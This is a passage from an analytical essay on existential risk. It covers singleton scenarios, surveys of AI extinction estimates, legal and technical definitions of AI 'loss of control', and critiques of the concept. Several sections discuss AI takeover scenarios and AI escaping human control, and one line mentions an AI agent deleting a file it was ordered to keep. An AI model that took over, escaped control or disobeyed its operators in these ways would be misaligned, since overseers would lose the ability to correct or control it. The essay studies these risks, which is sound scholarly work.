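That makes the future longer in expectation, but it does not make reducing risk astronomically valuable. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is still worth only a tenth of a century in each of those two worlds, because the dangerous world has a lot of risk to remove but not much of a future to protect, and the safe world has the opposite. The cut would be worth much more only if the same world had a high risk now and a low risk later.

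### Could a singleton end the danger?

Thorstad's paper sets aside the explanation that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the risks. In his 2022 post on the time of perils, he says this possibility becomes more important if the other explanations fail. Matthew Rendall draws on it in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He argues that building superintelligence may be dangerous only during the transition, after which a benign singleton might permanently prevent the other catastrophes.

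Bostrom had given similar reasons in 2013 for expecting a mature civilisation to be safe. It would have many colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. He also thought that a mature civilisation might need a singleton to avoid wars and destructive competition. If so, any civilisation that had avoided those outcomes would have a singleton, and could use it to coordinate against new threats.

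Thorstad's doubts about global unity apply only partly to a singleton. A world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and India and China each have more than 15 per cent. He considers even a twentyfold increase far too small to explain the fall in risk. But his calculation covers a government's motive for preventing catastrophes, and a singleton would also have the power to stop everyone else from causing them.

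Even if the singleton hypothesis were true, it would not by itself establish a time of perils, because it includes no date by which a singleton would form. If one could form only after fifty dangerous centuries, humanity would probably not survive long enough to benefit. The singleton would also have to be benign, which does not follow from the hypothesis. In Thorstad's model, extinction is the only catastrophe, so a permanent tyranny that kept people alive would count as complete success.

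Suppose that a singleton will form at the end of this century if humanity survives until then, and will reduce extinction risk to 0.1 per cent per century. There is an even chance that it will be good. Otherwise it will be a tyranny, under which each century is worth only 2 per cent as much as a century under a good singleton. Cutting this century's extinction risk from 20 to 18 per cent is then worth about 10 good centuries, compared with 20 if the singleton were certain to be good. Raising the chance that the singleton is good from 50 to 52 per cent is worth about 16. This is consistent with Maxipok, because the tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, but it means that preventing extinction could be less urgent than deciding what kind of singleton will form.

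The benefit of a good singleton also depends on how long it lasts. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and the 20 per cent risk returned permanently when it collapsed, the 10 per cent cut would be worth only about 0.3 centuries. With a one in a million chance of collapse each year, the cut would be worth about 18 centuries. A singleton would therefore end the danger only if it were extremely durable, and the same durability would make a bad singleton so terrible.

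Other developments might make the world safe without a singleton. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven that Carl Shulman expects to bring existential risk close to zero within a few centuries. They include cheap ways to detect and destroy dangerous germs, small supply chains that could recover quickly after a disaster, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI. Most of the seven could exist alongside many independent powers, but his last example, AI police that enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, would be close to a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

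So the case for reducing risk does not depend entirely on a singleton. But Shulman's list leaves open whether independent powers could cope with each new weapon before someone used it. If they could not, a pessimist who still wants to claim astronomical value will probably have to rely on a singleton that forms early, is benign and lasts.

The pessimist does not have to be confident that the risk will fall. Rendall thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a singleton or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, with a 5 per cent chance of falling to 0.1 per cent after this century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.1 centuries. If the risk might instead fall to one in a million, the same cut is worth about 1,000 centuries.

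In replies to comments on his post, Thorstad accepts that even a small probability can have this effect, but asks what justifies assigning that probability. He thinks it is unusual for a risk to rise sharply, soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever, and that this pattern should be given a very low probability unless there is a positive argument for it. Several commenters considered his doubts excessive, since a permanently high risk would be unusual too. Neither side can settle this from history, because humans have had nuclear weapons for less than a century. The 1,000 centuries in the last calculation come almost entirely from the assumption that a very safe world would stay safe for about a million centuries.

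## Is the concept too vague or too value-laden to guide research and policy?

Weighing existential risk against other aims requires some idea of how likely it is. Published estimates for AI range from less than one in a million to 99.99 per cent. People who follow the subject call such an estimate a "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, says such numbers are gut feelings.

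If the concept has no settled meaning, nobody can compare the estimates. If its meaning depends on contested values, governments have less reason to act on it.

### How estimates change with the question

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording of the survey's three questions about extinction. The general version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely this was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a time limit of 100 years.

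The median answer was 10 per cent for the version about control and 5 per cent for the other two. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. But in the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 47 per cent of those who saw the general version answered 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent of those who saw the version about control. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference was enough to double the median.

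AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey argues that similar answers to differently worded questions make the finding robust. The similarity could also mean that people were reporting a general level of worry and paying little attention to the exact event. In a broader question, all participants divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, and gave "extremely bad" an average of 9 per cent. The average answer to the general extinction question was 16 per cent, although extinction is only one kind of extremely bad outcome. This gap gives some support to the objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI threatens to cause it.

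A fixed number makes the question clearer. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. The median was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3 per cent among AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1 and 12 per cent. Lowering the threshold raised the estimates four- to sixfold, which is less than the eightfold difference between the two groups' estimates of extinction under the same definition.

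The format of the answer can matter far more. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. They later asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled the answers down, but percentages may pull them up, because people seldom use percentages for tiny chances. Practised forecasters may be less susceptible to these effects.

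### Why sceptics and the concerned disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In 2023 it brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning that the population would stay below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

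The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also did not expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best questions they found that would have an answer by 2030 was about tests of whether AI could operate autonomously. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

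The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. The institute changed the period and the outcomes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the convergence. But the sceptics clearly thought AI could do serious harm. They mostly doubted that it could destroy humanity within a century, partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

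### The newest estimates

These figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their comments suggest that they were not all estimating the same thing. One put extinction below 10 per cent and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but thought it might not be bad. Another excluded from the estimate any future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence.

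People who attend such a summit have probably already decided that the risk is serious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has a similar limitation. It asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the AI Impacts question, and their average answer beforehand was about 50 per cent, roughly three times the researchers' average.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used fixed thresholds for harm. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress until 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. The median was 62 per cent for a much smaller disaster, in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

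| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
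| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment (from any cause) | 2100 | 25% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The fixed thresholds make forecasts easier to check, but they fit the philosophical concept poorly. Suppose an AI takes over and leaves a few million people alive. The tournament would not have counted this as extinction. The 2023 study would have counted it only if the economy fell below $1 trillion a year, which might depend on whether the AI's own production was included. The 2026 survey would count it because billions of people had died, but would not count an equally permanent takeover that killed nobody.

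Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 per cent, because someone who thinks extinction is possible may worry more about something much more likely. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

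### How official and technical documents narrow the idea

Several recent laws and technical reports refer to "loss of control", which is narrower than existential catastrophe in some ways and broader in others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare definitions of the term in an Apollo Research playbook on the subject. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, described a loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require the loss to be irreversible. According to Axios, the 2026 edition of the safety report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

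Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence on how hard the harm is to stop. They then divide the scenarios into three classes:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
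- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity goes extinct.

An AI takeover that spares a few million people does not clearly fit this scheme. It is not bounded, because nobody can reverse it, and it is not strict if "strict" means extinction. Stix and colleagues deliberately exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. This keeps the playbook practical but omits the outcomes that led philosophers to define existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction.

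*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes permanent disempowerment, which it defines as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the future and of any realistic way to restore it. People might still be alive and prosperous, so the definition covers a benevolent AI singleton, which would not be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's formula if people flourished. It leaves out a future in which people stay in charge but waste nearly everything.

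Legal definitions of catastrophic risk set a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain losses of control. Neither rule requires the harm to be permanent, and a gradual loss of human influence might never produce an incident to report.

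The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control by a list of alternatives, one of which is that an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers an AI agent that deletes a file it was told to keep. The table shows how much these definitions can differ, with the loss of most expected value in the last column for comparison.

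| Outcome | No clear path to regaining control | Strict loss of control, read as extinction | Permanent human disempowerment | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over against its designers' wishes and spares a few million people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI takes over against its designers' wishes, and people flourish | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
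| A few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else for ever | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a file it had orders to keep | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The third row is the most serious omission. A law or safety test that covers only AI escaping human control will miss a permanent tyranny built with AI that does exactly what its owners want.

It still makes sense for regulators to set thresholds below existential catastrophe. If a law applied only once humanity had lost most of its potential, there might be nobody left to enforce it, and nobody could observe in advance that the loss was permanent. An incident that kills 50 people can serve as a warning long before then.

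Researchers can also make progress without agreeing on exactly how much value must be lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks one route to catastrophe into steps: AI fails or is used hazardously, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and recovery fails. An engineer can test whether a power grid would keep running after an AI-assisted cyberattack, and an agricultural scientist can study whether survivors of a collapse could feed themselves. Vagueness is a bigger problem for surveys. Researchers could improve them by asking the same people about extinction, collapse and disempowerment separately, with one deadline, and by asking whether life after disempowerment would be good.

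### Whose idea of humanity's potential?

Many objections about values apply to a particular definition or use of the concept rather than to the concept itself. If choosing a different definition resolves an objection, it counts only against the original definition. If keeping the definition but acting on it differently resolves the objection, it counts against that use. An objection counts against the concept itself only if neither change resolves it.

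In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. They trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should matter most in decisions today. On this approach, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, and failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that most people do not hold these values. They consider relying on such values philosophically weak in a field that speaks for humanity as a whole, and undemocratic, particularly because the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks.

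Torres describes a hypothetical world that supports this objection. Within a decade, people cure Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, life expectancy reaches 95, and the population settles at eight billion. Technological progress then stops for ever, and humanity lives in these conditions for a billion years. Under Bostrom's classification, this stagnation is an existential catastrophe if it begins before humanity reaches technological maturity.

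Calculations of astronomical value lead to the same conclusion. A billion years of that world would contain about 8 × 10^16 lives. By the highest estimate in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 10^29 lives. The billion-year civilisation would therefore count for less than a trillionth of the value lost in one second of delay.

A supporter of the concept can reject that verdict, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition lets its users decide what makes a future valuable. The concept also requires much less than the three beliefs Cremer and Kemp list. A supporter need only think that the future could contain much more of value than the present, and that people have a duty to protect it. An environmentalist or a religious traditionalist could believe both without wanting to become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore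 counts strongly against Bostrom's idea of technological maturity, and against anyone who combines it with the total view and presents the result as neutral.

Changing the definition answers only part of the objection. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction would remove most of the disagreement about values, but it would also exclude permanent tyranny. A definition that covers tyranny has to include some judgement about what makes a future good, so it probably can't be nearly neutral. This limits the concept but doesn't make it unusable. Definitions of poverty also depend on judgements about what people need, and governments use them after arguing about where to set the threshold.

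### Who gets to decide

The democratic part of the objection is more serious because so few people fund the field that their assumptions can shape which definitions and scenarios its researchers study. Cremer and Kemp calculated in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. It had also given over $14 million to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

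One reply is that small communities often specialise. Other ethical views have far more influence over most charities, universities and public budgets, so it need not be a problem if longtermists are unusually numerous in one field. This reply is persuasive for private research, but less so when a small group's priorities become public policy. However, the legal definitions show little sign of techno-utopian assumptions and do not depend on the settlement of space. California's lawmakers wrote about deaths, injuries and property damage, and RAND's report to Congress used "existential" to mean human extinction.

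In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence is motivated by a bundle of ideological movements they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, partly because of a shared ambition to improve the human stock. In their view, companies use promises of utopia and warnings of extinction to justify building systems that harm people now, often marginalised people, while avoiding accountability. They would prefer developers to build systems with well-defined purposes, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

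Whether an AI could permanently disempower humanity does not depend on what the people who first worried about it believed. Concern also extends beyond the movements in the bundle, since a majority of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extinction or a similar outcome. But the history may explain why some catastrophes receive more attention than others, and why a company might cite the danger of AI as a reason to build it first. These are objections to how people use the concept. The argument about testing is compatible with the concept, and many people who fear an AI takeover would agree with that argument.

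### Misuse of large numbers

The mathematician Olle Häggström worries about what would happen if politicians took the expected-value argument literally. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The president can remove that chance only by destroying the country with nuclear weapons. If the future holds 10^16 lives, Bostrom's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth, a one in a million chance of losing them amounts to ten billion lives in expectation. That is more than a hundred times Germany's population of about 84 million, so the argument taken literally would favor the attack.

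The attack might well raise the risk of a wider nuclear war by more than one in a million, in which case it would be wrong even on expected-value grounds. Häggström does not want to rely on that, and concludes that some things are impermissible however much future value is at stake. Someone can hold that view and still define existential catastrophe by expected value, because the definition covers only how much an event would destroy, not what people may do to prevent it. His example therefore counts against using expected value as the only guide to action, and applying Maxipok without qualification could go wrong in the same way.

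In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that calculations about extinction have a false precision because their probabilities are personal judgements, not observed frequencies. They also argue that the calculations look neutral, since nearly everyone opposes extinction, but don't give proper weight to dignity or human rights, which are harder to quantify.

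The complaint about precision is partly right. Governments should not set a budget to the nearest per cent using an estimate that can change 600,000-fold with the format of the answer. But they also have to judge the chance of a war or a new pandemic without a long series of similar cases. If they refuse to state a probability, they are still making a judgement, and it can be harder to criticise.

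Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with long causal chains. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with an existential threat. The concept can include such a chain, which closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but longtermists may still neglect these dangers. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 people surveyed wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take power, for instance by creating a permanent authoritarian state. This suggests that many insiders also think the field has paid too little attention to that danger.

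### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A more practical objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics usually point to discrimination, invasions of privacy and threats to workers' rights. Loi and colleagues add that distant risks are convenient for AI companies, because their profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

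Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these outcomes were or how much they would matter.

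Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

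In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.45 before correction. Those figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

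The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Ministers and foundations must decide how to use limited time and money, a choice the participants did not face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the experiments and treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, regulation, and which experts governments listen to. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

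Whether money for existential risk comes at the expense of work on present harms depends on where it would otherwise go. A donor who stopped paying for research on AI takeover might fund research on biased hiring software, but might just as well fund pandemic prevention or malaria nets. A single law can address both concerns. The EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI in hiring, and the code of practice under the same law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control of them. The two concerns could still compete for officials' time, and the best evidence would come from comparing what regulators did before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

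Even if distraction were common, it would be a reason to divide attention differently, not a fault in the concept. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, find that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating extinction to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners discuss jobs, relationships and mental health.
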